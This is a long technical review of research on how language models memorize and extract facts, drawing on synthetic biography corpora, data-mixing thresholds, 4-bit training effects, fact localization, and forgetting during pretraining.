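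Llama also invents details. The request for Nicole Kevin Pratt's biography listed a management degree from Haverford College, a birthday in 1977, a childhood in Baltimore and a job at Procter & Gamble in Cincinnati. Llama added that she is a vice president, joined the company in 2000, and has a husband and three children. It also wrote that Hunter Bennett Kenny, born in 2033, interned for the New York senator Chuck Schumer.

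Llama can also change the facts it is given. It writes "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" in one biography and "Baltimore, Maryland" for "Baltimore, MD" in another. Pratt's biography says she lives in Cincinnati, although the request gave it as the place where she worked. A model trained on this text still has to answer "Cincinnati, OH" when asked where she worked. The bioS templates avoid such mismatches because they always contain the answer in the exact form the test requires.

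### The same failure in a larger model

Because bioR is harder, Allen-Zhu and Li used a model with 302 million parameters instead of 124 million and trained it for almost twice as many steps. The table gives accuracy on questions about held-out people.

| | bioS | bioR |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124M | 302M |
| Passes through the single biographies before fine-tuning | 540 | 1,000 |
| Mixed training, one biography | 86.6% | 77.7% |
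| Two-stage training, one biography | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Two-stage training, five biographies | 41% reworded, 96.6% reworded and shuffled | Higher than with one |

A model with 682 million parameters also failed on bioR when it had one biography per person, even after 1,350 passes, so template sentences don't explain the failure. Mixed training again largely solves the problem. The drop in accuracy from 86.6% on template-filled biographies to 77.7% on bioR probably understates how much harder the model-written text is, since the bioR model was larger and trained for longer.

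Other conclusions also hold for both kinds of biography. Adding well-described celebrities to the corpus helps the model extract facts about people with only one biography, and probes can read attributes earlier in the text when the corpus describes each person in more varied ways.

The finding that sentence order matters more than wording comes only from bioS. Llama changes both whenever it writes a new biography, so their effects can't be separated in bioR. A single bioR biography is most like a bioS biography shuffled once, and the model trained on those bioS biographies scored only 4.4%. The score on bioR may be higher because Llama tends to repeat part of the name next to a fact, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this.

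### What templates make possible

Templates let researchers change one property of a corpus without changing the rest. In their capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li took this further with a corpus whose sentences assign values to numbered attributes, such as a person's "ID 7". They varied the number of attributes per person from 1 to 50, the number of parts in each value from 1 to 50, and the number of options for each part from 10 to 10,000. Across these ranges, the best models always stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

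The information in a template corpus is also countable. Each person in bioS has 47.6 bits of attributes, but the number of bits needed to store Pratt's three children is unknown, because Llama did not draw that detail from a known list. For the capacity experiments, Llama 2 wrote 40 biographies of each person, for up to a million people. Models trained on these texts stored slightly less than those trained on the templates, though still about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to irrelevant material that Llama 2 added. Because the loss was small, the models evidently did not have to store all 40 sets of invented details in full.

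A program that fills in a template can record where each answer begins. Researchers need these positions to measure the attribute loss and to place a probe just before an attribute. With model-written text, they have to find the answers first, and a search for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" will miss "MIT".

How a study tests its model can determine how its templates are worded. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model with held-back wordings instead of questions, so the words before each answer had to identify the person. A sentence like "Durham, NC is where Marian Tobias Kestrel grew up" would not work, because the model would have to predict the city before reaching her name.

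### What templates leave out

BioR reduces only the most obvious of the three main drawbacks, regular wording. The other two, independent attributes and uniform frequency, remain. Llama wrote bioR from the same randomly drawn facts, so a music degree is as common among oil company employees in bioR as in bioS. Everyone also has the same number of biographies, except in the celebrity experiment.

Real people's attributes are correlated. Graduates of a given university are more likely to have certain birthplaces and employers, so a model can lower its loss by learning these tendencies without learning anything about individuals. This might encourage the model to predict facts from other facts instead of from the name, or it might discourage that, because loose tendencies identify a person less reliably than a fixed text does. Neither corpus can show which effect occurs. Having every person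 appear equally often also matters, since models learn faster when some people appear more often than others.

Some researchers have linked the people in invented biographies to one another. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used 39 relations, such as spouse and business partner, to create questions that take several steps to answer. For example, a model may have to find an editor's business partner and then that person's occupation. They used familiar relations instead of meaningless symbols because they were training a pretrained model, which had already learned what words like "spouse" mean. The model still can't have seen the answers before, because the names are new.

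### Changing the background and the position separately

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) used artificial token sequences instead of English to test analogues of wording and order separately. Each sequence has 50 tokens. Two of them form a fact, like a person and an employer, with the "person" in the first half of the sequence and the "employer" in the second. The other 48 are filler, which a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends on earlier ones, generates from a vocabulary of three tokens.

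In this experiment, a template is a rule for generating filler plus two positions for the fact. The researchers used ten templates and 100 facts, and paired each fact with between one and nine templates. Each fact appeared about equally often, however many templates it was paired with. The researchers then placed known facts in templates those facts had never appeared in, gave the model the first half of the sequence, and checked whether it produced the right "employer" in the second half.

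| What differs between templates | Each fact in one or two templates | Each fact in nine templates |
|---|---|---|
| Filler only | Succeeds after a slight delay | Succeeds, but learns more slowly |
| Positions only | Fails badly | Succeeds with little delay |
| Both | Fails | Succeeds, but learns more slowly |

The models that failed still failed after more training. At 3,000 steps, models with a moderate number of templates per fact did best, and those with the most variety caught up only later.

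These results agree with the bioS finding that varying the order has a larger effect than varying the wording. But the cause can't be exactly the same. Each sequence contains only one fact, so a fixed position can harm recall even when the model has no earlier facts to use as clues. Misplaced answers alone don't explain the errors, because Behnia and colleagues counted the right "employer" as correct anywhere in the second half. However, filler made from three tokens is a crude substitute for English phrasing, and the test was to continue a sequence, not to answer a question.

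The researchers also looked for the part of the network responsible. They froze all but the output layer of a model that had learned each fact in one template, then retrained that layer on varied data, which barely helped. When the frozen layers came from a model trained on varied data, an output layer trained on one template per fact achieved perfect recall. Low variety had thus damaged the hidden states, which fits the failure of fine-tuning to make facts recoverable in bioS.

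### One fact in two formats

A model that learns a person's employer from both a biography and a question-answer pair could store the fact once or twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* describes a way to tell which, using 15,000 invented people who all appear in both formats. The baseline for storing everything twice is a model trained on a version of the data in which each format has its own vocabulary, so "Microsoft" in a biography and "Microsoft" in an answer are unrelated tokens. This model shared almost nothing between the formats, and its accuracy was close to zero when it had to use facts from one format in the other.

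| Training data | Biography facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

The model scored below both 51.5% and 83.8%. Its score should have been closer to 83.8% if a shared vocabulary had helped it store each fact once. The harm was limited to the biographies, which the paper attributes to the questions being less ambiguous.

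The paper's experiments on ordinary web text suggest that separate vocabularies need not make learning less efficient. When matching tokens in the different vocabularies started with identical vectors, the models learned as efficiently as with a single vocabulary. A solution shared across the vocabularies therefore exists, but training from an ordinary random start doesn't reach it.

The biography scores may reflect slow learning more than limited storage capacity. The learning rate was 0.00002, a fiftieth of the peak rate in bioS, and even the model trained only on biographies missed a sixth of the facts after about 5,780 exposures to each. The architecture also processes only 64 tokens at a time, fewer than an average bioS biography contains, so it may have processed some facts separately from the person's name.

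The result also differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training, in which the questions helped the model learn the biographies. Formats can therefore interfere with each other, but they do not always do so.

### Invented events and authors

Other researchers have built collections of invented facts that are less formulaic than filled-in templates, including two in 2024. Chang and colleagues made one of these, Fictional Knowledge, for adding new facts during pretraining. It contains passages about invented subjects, many of them futuristic, such as interstellar travel. Its test items are sentences missing a final name or other specific term, rather than questions.

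TOFU, a dataset for testing whether a model can unlearn facts, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. The release does not include the underlying documents, which came from a fill-in-the-blank template, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model can answer questions after reading only documents.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues created FictionalQA to provide both. They had GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, invent 100 events and expand each into a structured sheet of people, places, dates and causes. From each sheet, GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents:

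- five news articles
- three social media feeds
- three corporate manuals
- two encyclopedia entries
- two blog posts

GPT-4o also wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents, 7,500 in all, such as who is responsible for some AI-driven ice cream carts (the answer is Lila Sorvino). The researchers removed duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036.

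One study trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% web text. The mixture included none of the multiple-choice questions used to test the models. Accuracy on those questions rose after training, and larger models improved more. Training on web text alone did not produce this gain.

The researchers also left a third of the events out of training and tested the model on those. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with four choices per question.

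| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points for events the model had trained on and by 12.9 for events it had not. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from something other than learning the particular facts. The model may have learned what kinds of names and phrases GPT-4o tends to invent, or which kind of answer fits which question. Some wrong choices were easy to rule out this way. "Western and Eastern", for instance, appeared as a choice in almost a third of the questions, including one about who discovered a phenomenon.

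In bioS, general learning of this kind cannot raise accuracy on people the model has never seen above the known guessing rate. With model-written facts, researchers have to measure its effect by leaving some facts out of training.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on the structured sheets instead of the documents. These models memorized the sheets almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. This resembles the failure with single biographies, where stating each fact clearly was not enough. However, the training data had only about 66 sheets, compared with about 1,000 documents when the researchers split the documents by event, so the sheets repeated much more often. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the sheets' list-like form from the effects of repetition and low variety.

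### Which corpus for which question

No collection is best for every purpose. Greater realism usually makes it harder to know exactly what a model could have learned or guessed.

| To find out | Suitable corpus | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether wording or order prevents extraction | bioS | Very regular text |
| How many bits a model stores | bioS | Unrelated attributes |
| Whether a result survives freer writing | bioR | Wording and order change together |
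| How a fact's position affects recall | Behnia and colleagues' sequences | No real language |
| Whether models can connect several facts | Cheng and colleagues' linked biographies | Adds reasoning to recall |
| What models learn from realistic documents | FictionalQA | Needs left-out events as a control |
| Whether a model can complete newly added facts | Fictional Knowledge | No ordinary questions |
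| Whether a model can unlearn facts | TOFU | No released documents |

Template biographies are also used to compare model architectures. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu argues that small pretraining runs on real text are too noisy for this, since random variation can change benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. One of the paper's five artificial tasks instead measures how many bits per parameter a model stores from biographies of 50,000 to 2 million people. Each person appears 100 times rather than 1,000, because most architectures store about the same amount after 1,000 exposures.

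At 100 exposures, the gated feed-forward networks used in Llama models store about 30% less than simpler ones. Allen-Zhu recovers about half of this loss with Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token, can acquire ten times less knowledge than ordinary models at the same number of exposures. Canon layers recover at least half of that loss.

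An architecture that scores well on biographies can do worse on other tasks. Allen-Zhu also tested linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of attending to every token. When all the models had Canon layers, the linear ones stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but the transformers could follow reasoning chains two to four times as long.

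## Biographies mixed into web text

Developers train language models mostly on web pages. Sources denser in facts, such as encyclopedias, make up a small share, and Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of the open model OLMo 2. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* describes experiments with a similar mixture, in which biographies of invented people made up a fraction of the training data and ordinary web text made up the rest. When the biographies' share was below a certain threshold, a small model learned facts about almost none of the people, even after training on each person's biography about 3,000 times.

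### A hundred passes at a share of one-tenth

The people have the same attributes as in bioS, except the company city. Each of the five remaining attributes has five sentence templates, and every sentence contains the person's full name. Whenever a person comes up in training, the program picks new templates and shuffles the sentences. The rest of the text is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages with more than a trillion tokens.

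In one run, the corpus has 320,000 people, biographies make up a share of 0.1, and training covers 32 billion tokens. At about 100 tokens per biography, the numbers work out as follows:

> biography tokens in the run = 0.1 × 32 billion = 3.2 billion
>
> tokens in one pass through everyone = 320,000 × 100 = 32 million
>
> passes = 3.2 billion / 32 million = 100

The other 28.8 billion tokens are web pages, and the model trains on each page at most once. A given person appears about once in 320 million tokens, or once every 300 training steps.

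To test the model, the researchers give it the start of a sentence, such as "Marian Tobias Kestrel's birthplace is", and check whether it continues with exactly "Durham, NC". The model trained on this wording, so this tests completion rather than question answering. But the prompt contains no other facts about Kestrel, so the model has to get the city from her name. Guessing would score 0.44% on average.

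### The point where learning starts

With 320,000 people and 32 billion tokens, a 70-million-parameter model gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Model size has a threshold too. At a fixed share of biographies, accuracy stayed near zero as model size increased from 14 million parameters, then rose quickly to more than 60%. Smaller shares required larger models. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, learned almost nothing at a share of 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. The researchers also found a threshold in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, in experiments with far fewer people and shorter training runs.

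A larger share also means more passes through the biographies, which could explain the improvement by itself. Another set of runs rules this out, because the 70-million-parameter model made about 400 passes through the biographies in each:

| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.5% |

Accuracy also stayed near zero when the researchers extended the run with 20% biographies to 512 billion tokens, which exposed the model to each person about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, trained only on biographies, needed just 540 passes to complete almost all of them.

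The researchers also measured how many steps the model needed to reach a given accuracy. At shares above 40%, the number grew in proportion to 1/share, so the model needed about the same number of exposures each time. At smaller shares it grew much faster. For 40% accuracy, the results at shares of 30% and above fit an exponential curve:

> training steps = A × exp(1.51 / share)

According to this curve, cutting the share from 40% to 25% should make training about 9.7 times longer, although each person appears only 1.6 times less often. Training at 25% actually took more than twice as many steps as the curve predicts.

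### Why a model with room to spare ignores people

The 70-million-parameter model is large enough to store the facts. The attributes of 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits, and the model could hold 140 million bits at the rate of 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated. It also learned most of the facts when biographies made up 80% of the training text.

The researchers' explanation is that the facts compete with the web text for the same space. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so an ideal model would use each bit of capacity where it lowers that average most. It should store facts about people only if

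> r × p > (1 − r) × s

Here r is the share of biographies, p is how often each fact comes up within them, and s is how much one more bit of capacity would lower the loss on web text. Raising r from 20% to 40% increases r/(1 − r) from 0.25 to 0.67, which makes a stored fact almost three times as valuable relative to web text.

The jump is sudden because every person appears equally often, so all the facts become worth storing at the same point. When the corpus contains only biographies, no other text competes with them, and the number of facts learned grows with model size.

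Larger models have a lower threshold because they have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so s is smaller. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as a power law with exponent α, then

> lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test this, the researchers mixed biographies of 10,000 people into web text at a share of 1%, with some people appearing much more often than others. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. Doubling the model's size therefore let it learn facts that were about 2.2 times rarer, close to the predicted 2.4.

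This experiment also shows that there is no universal minimum share, because the share needed depends on how often each person comes up. A share of 1% was enough for the most frequent people in a small population, but with 320,000 people even a large share leaves long gaps between appearances of the same person.

The theory describes what an ideal model would learn after enough training, not how quickly a real one learns it. Slow learning could also produce a threshold. Chang and colleagues suggested that a model never learns a fact that comes up too rarely, because it forgets the fact between exposures. If so, more passes at the same frequency would not help either.

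The researchers also found similar thresholds when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, which limited space alone does not easily explain. The rule should take few bits to store and applies to every example, so it should be worth learning even when those examples are a small share of the training data. The agreement between the two exponents is good evidence that facts and web text compete for space, but difficulty in learning probably contributes to the thresholds as well.

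### Removing people to learn more facts

If frequency is the problem, a developer can include fewer people while keeping biographies' share of the training data the same, so that each person appears more often. The researchers tried this with the 410-million-parameter model at a share of 20%. The accuracies in the table cover all 1.28 million people, including those they removed from training.

| People kept | Each person comes up once in | Accuracy |
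|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 640 million tokens | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 400 million tokens | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 360 million tokens | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 320 million tokens | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 160 million tokens | 23.5% |

Removing 44% of the people raised accuracy nearly a hundredfold, while removing 37.5% barely changed it. Keeping everyone and raising the biographies' share to 30% left accuracy on the biographies at 0.45% and lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 2.1 percentage points compared with a model trained on web text alone. With 720,000 people at a share of 20%, the benchmark average fell by 1.1 points.

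The second remedy keeps every person in the data and adds shorter statements of their facts. The researchers tested it on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 real people, each with ten paraphrases. They added short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation, then continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model, with biographies making up 10% of the training data. When the added lines totaled a tenth of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At three-tenths, it learned 20 times as many. Removing half of the people instead gave a fourfold improvement.

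Both remedies have drawbacks that these figures don't show. The first makes no attempt to teach the model about the people it removes. The researchers tested the second only on birth years and months, which the short lines state directly, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned anything more from the rest of each paragraph.

### Rare facts and 4-bit arithmetic

Numerical precision during training also affects how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers but have begun to use 4-bit formats, which they judge mainly by the loss. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested whether a 4-bit model with nearly the same loss as a 16-bit model learns rare facts equally well.

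The experiments used small transformers with about 26 million parameters, excluding embeddings, trained on biographies with six attributes and five templates for each. The people were split into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. One corpus contained only biographies. The other mixed biographies of 20,000 people, as separate documents, with FineWeb-Edu pages, and the biographies made up 7.2% of its billion tokens.

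Lu and Zhang compared ordinary 16-bit training with training in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. They simulated NVFP4 by rounding the inputs to most of the model's matrix multiplications, then calculated how many times more exposures the 4-bit model needed to reach the same recall.

| Comparison with 16-bit training | Biographies only | Mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
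| Exposures needed | 1.32 times | 1.52 times |
| Exposures needed, both models tested in 16 bits | 1.26 times | 1.30 times |
| Exposures needed, models compared at equal loss | 1.25 times | 1.22 times |

Based on the second row, a fact that takes 20 exposures to learn in 16-bit training would take about 26 in 4-bit training with the pure corpus and 30 with the mixed one. 4-bit training slowed the learning of facts in all six runs in each setting. The comparison at equal loss is less certain for the mixed corpus. When Lu and Zhang also tested both models in 16 bits, the figure fell to 1.11, with an uncertainty range that includes the possibility of no difference.

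In the pure corpus, the 4-bit model was furthest behind on people who appeared two to four times, and it had nearly caught up on those who appeared 32 times or more. In the mixed corpus, by contrast, the gap was largest, at 17 percentage points, for people who appeared 32 times. Models at both precisions seldom learned facts from eight or fewer exposures in that corpus.

Overall loss hides the problem because it gives frequent facts more weight. In the pure corpus, people who appear 256 times account for half of all attribute tokens, and both models recall their attributes. 4-bit training raises the attribute loss by 0.32 nats when every fact counts equally, but by only 0.04 nats when facts are weighted by frequency. In the mixed setting, the validation text is web pages without any of the biographies, so validation loss can't measure recall of the people in them.

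Part of the damage barely affects the loss even in the pure corpus. Lu and Zhang used 4-bit numbers only for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters. The loss rose by 0.1%, but the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures. Adding random noise of a similar size and pattern to 16-bit training had about the same effect.

Judging fixes by loss can therefore overstate how well they work. An adapted version of NVIDIA's training recipe removed 60% of the loss gap in the pure corpus but only 42% of the extra exposures (on a logarithmic scale). In the mixed corpus, it removed 41% of the loss gap and 12% of the extra exposures, although the 12% figure is very uncertain. Switching to 16 bits for the last fifth of training did not repair facts that the model had trained on only before the switch.

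### What carries over from pure biographies

Varied descriptions still help a model retrieve facts from a name. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies of invented people into 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each biography appeared up to 256 times, always in the same words. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied a missing attribute with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included the biography up to that point, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the name.

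When the researchers replaced the exact copies with paraphrases, the larger model did better when prompted with only the name, at least for people who appeared often. Most attributes were also harder to retrieve from a short prompt if they came later in the biography. Both results resemble those from bioS but are harder to interpret, because nationality influences the choice of names, birthplaces and universities, so a model can sometimes make a good guess.

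All the inserted texts in these experiments, including book passages and test questions, made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is about one every 6 billion, far rarer than in the experiments where small models learned nothing. Larger models should be able to learn rarer facts, but exact copies may also be easier to memorize than biographies that change every time.

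When biographies are mixed into web text, the number of exposures predicts much less reliably what a model will learn. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorization when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. Timing also mattered. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them by the end. Experiments that train only on biographies would usually miss this effect, because every person's biography keeps appearing until training ends.

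The celebrity effect remains untested in this setting. In the 1% mixture with unequal frequencies, the models learned facts about the most frequent people but not the rarest, so learning facts about some people does not guarantee that a model will store facts about the others. Because everyone in that corpus had varied biographies, the experiment can't show whether including frequent, well-described people would make memorized facts about others easier to extract.

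Probing has not produced a usable result either. Lu and Zhang trained a probe on 20,000 people to read attributes from the name, but it did no better than chance on any model, including those that could recall many of the facts. In a small control model, even a probe placed just before the answer found only about half of the facts the model could produce. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their probes on 50,000 people, so Lu and Zhang's may have had too few examples, and their failure is not evidence that mixed training stores facts somewhere other than at the name.

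The main gap in this research is question answering. The data-mixing experiments and Lu and Zhang's study tested models on sentences worded as in training, and Wei and colleagues also used unfinished statements as prompts for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions after mixing biographies with Wikipedia and books and got poor results, but each person had only one biography. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions after mixed training, using invented events and models already trained on English.

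A direct test would be to train a model from scratch on web text mixed with enough varied biographies to pass the threshold, fine-tune it on questions about half of the people, and ask it about the rest. The model would probably answer many of the questions, because the biographies in the data-mixing experiments already have shuffled sentences and repeated full names, which worked well in bioS. But the experiments so far have tested only whether models can complete sentences.

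## What natural text shows

Researchers can control how often an invented person appears in a corpus, even when most of it is web pages, but they lose that control with real facts. Real facts are correlated, some appear far more often than others, and many are already paired with a question on web pages. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents also appears in many wordings, so repetition and variety increase together.

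Evidence from natural text supports some of the biography findings more strongly than others. There is good causal evidence that models retrieve facts through names, weaker evidence on variety, and no direct test of the plateau.

### Facts at the name

The first evidence that language models look up a fact at its subject's name came from models trained on web text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts about facts it could already complete, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the subject's name and then restored one hidden state at a time. The states that brought back the answer were at the last token of the name, in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt, in the late layers. The result at the name suggests that GPT-2 XL looks up the fact there, mostly in the feed-forward networks.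 *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* later found that states at the same two positions brought back the answer in other models, with those at the end of the prompt again in the late layers.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) instead blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention in the middle and upper layers from the end of the prompt to the subject's name often made the model lose the answer. By that depth, the hidden state at the name contained many of the subject's attributes, including ones not needed to complete the prompt. The three-step account of recall in the plateau experiments comes largely from this work.

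In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of about 1,500 athletes plays. A few early feed-forward layers did most of the lookup, and after those layers a linear probe could read the sport at the last token of the athlete's name. But the researchers found no simple account of what the individual neurons contribute.

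A successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the model stores the fact there. Meng and colleagues could change a fact by editing a single feed-forward matrix in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the model stored the fact in those layers. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that how well an edit to a layer works is almost unrelated to how much restoring that layer brings back the answer.

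Disturbing or blocking the name removes the answer, which is causal evidence that these models use the name. But the researchers tested only facts that the models already got right. If a model could recite a fact only as part of its original paragraph, as the first bioS model did, the tests would have left that fact out. The interventions also don't show what kind of training text leads a model to store facts at the name. Allen-Zhu and Li found this out for invented people by changing the corpus and repeating the biography probes, but nobody has done the equivalent with real articles.

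### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of repetition and variety in ordinary pretraining, reported in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects into the usual web text. One passage describes a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some ten times in different paraphrases, and some only once. The repeated passages appeared every 100 training steps.

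After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the short phrase ending a test sentence, such as "Zorgon's leadership". Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and others combined several of its statements. The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model learns a fact when the small gains from repeated exposures add up faster than they fade.

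Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences. Those gains also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had improved by about the same amount. To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated R, the share of the total gain that remains t steps after its last peak:

> change in R ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

A gain that follows this rule loses the same share of its original size each time t doubles, and a larger value of a means faster forgetting. The table gives a for the 7-billion-parameter model at three points in its pretraining.

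| Tokens of earlier training | Reworded sentences, exact copies | Reworded sentences, paraphrases | Combined statements, exact copies | Combined statements, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Paraphrasing slowed forgetting at the first two points. At the third, it made no difference for reworded sentences, and the gains on combined statements faded faster with paraphrases than with copies.

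Both groups of passages had the same number of exposures, so this is a causal test of variety. The benefit is much smaller than in bioS, where five wordings in the same order raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%. This may be because ten copies of a passage, compared with about 540 passes in bioS, are too few for the model to start relying on the surrounding facts, so paraphrasing would have little to correct. In *Hubble*, paraphrases helped mainly for people who appeared often, which fits this explanation.

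The test also measures the probability a model assigns to a phrase at the end of a sentence, and completing a sentence is easier than answering a question. A fact can become much more probable and still be far less probable than the model's most probable completion.

The larger OLMo model gained more from each exposure to a new fact than the smaller one, but models further along in pretraining gained no more than earlier ones. When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gain was projected to disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens.

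### Counting facts in a real corpus

If gains add up, a model should recall frequent facts best. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They checked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's recall of 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages, at many points during its training. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris".

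After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation presumably describes groups of facts with similar frequencies, since the model either recalls a single fact or does not.

Frequency is a much weaker predictor of whether the model knows an individual fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the best cutoff in each language, counting facts above it as known and facts below it as unknown. For English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which correctly classified 82% of the facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked almost as well. The model still gave wrong answers for about 200 of the facts above the cutoff.

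The counts may also be much too high, because a document can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. And because the study is observational, it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effects of varied wording or of questions in the training data.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) produced better counts by labeling mentions of people, places and other subjects throughout English Wikipedia. The labels cover pronouns and descriptions, so "the team" counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills where it refers to them. A search for "Buffalo" would miss that mention and also return passages about the city.

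They then trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text and tested them on unfinished statements such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". Accuracy was 66% when the subject and answer often appeared together in the text, but only 7.4% overall. Encyclopedia articles contain few quiz questions, so these results are better evidence than OLMo's scores that a model can retrieve a fact from a name after training on ordinary prose. Some of the answers may still be guesses based on related facts.

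The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number of times people had viewed the subject's page. Larger models did better on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones. This would fit the mixing experiments, whose measured exponent implies that a model six times as large can learn facts about eight times rarer. For example, the number of passages a model needs to learn a fact could fall from 800 to 100, and the larger model would still not learn the rarest facts.

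How often a fact appeared did not fully determine whether the models learned it. Gottesman and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared its answers with the facts that had appeared since the previous test. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those that had appeared in only 1 to 10. Some of these changes may be noise, because a small shift in probabilities can change the model's answer when two candidates are almost equally likely.

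They also compared passages that name both the subject and the answer with passages that use a pronoun or an alias for at least one of them. Among facts with more than ten shared passages, those answered correctly had a slightly higher proportion of explicit names, and the difference was clearer above 1,000 passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts, which nearly always had explicit names.

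This agrees with bioS, where replacing "she" with the person's full name improved extraction. But the evidence from Wikipedia is correlational. Passages that repeat a name may also be simpler, or state the fact more directly. Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing pronouns with names in the training text and training the model again.

### Looking for a plateau

In the biography experiments, models first learn which answers are common, then plateau, then learn facts about individuals. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) also describe three phases in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, but theirs are different.

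The study examined passages that fully trained Pythia models can recite. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model size, the study used 32 memorized passages that appear more than five times in the training data and 32 that appear up to five times. It compared these with 64 passages that the model can't recite, divided by frequency in the same way.

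Pythia-1B's loss on the frequent memorized passages separated from its loss on the comparison passages after 256 steps. Its loss on the rarer memorized passages separated after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. Eichin and colleagues place the boundaries between their phases at around steps 5,000 and 20,000. Most memorization develops early, and later training mainly refines and maintains it.

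There is no long plateau before learning starts. This does not contradict the biography results, because a model can recite a passage by predicting each word from the words just before it, without having to find a fact from a name. The first bioS model seems to have completed its biographies this way. Averages over many passages could also hide plateaus that end at different times.

The researchers also estimated how updates from other training text affect each memorized passage. These updates tended to undo the memorization of frequently repeated passages, which would explain why the model needs the repetitions. They had less of this effect on passages memorized from a few occurrences. In the experiment with Zorgon, other text could also erase what the model had just learned.

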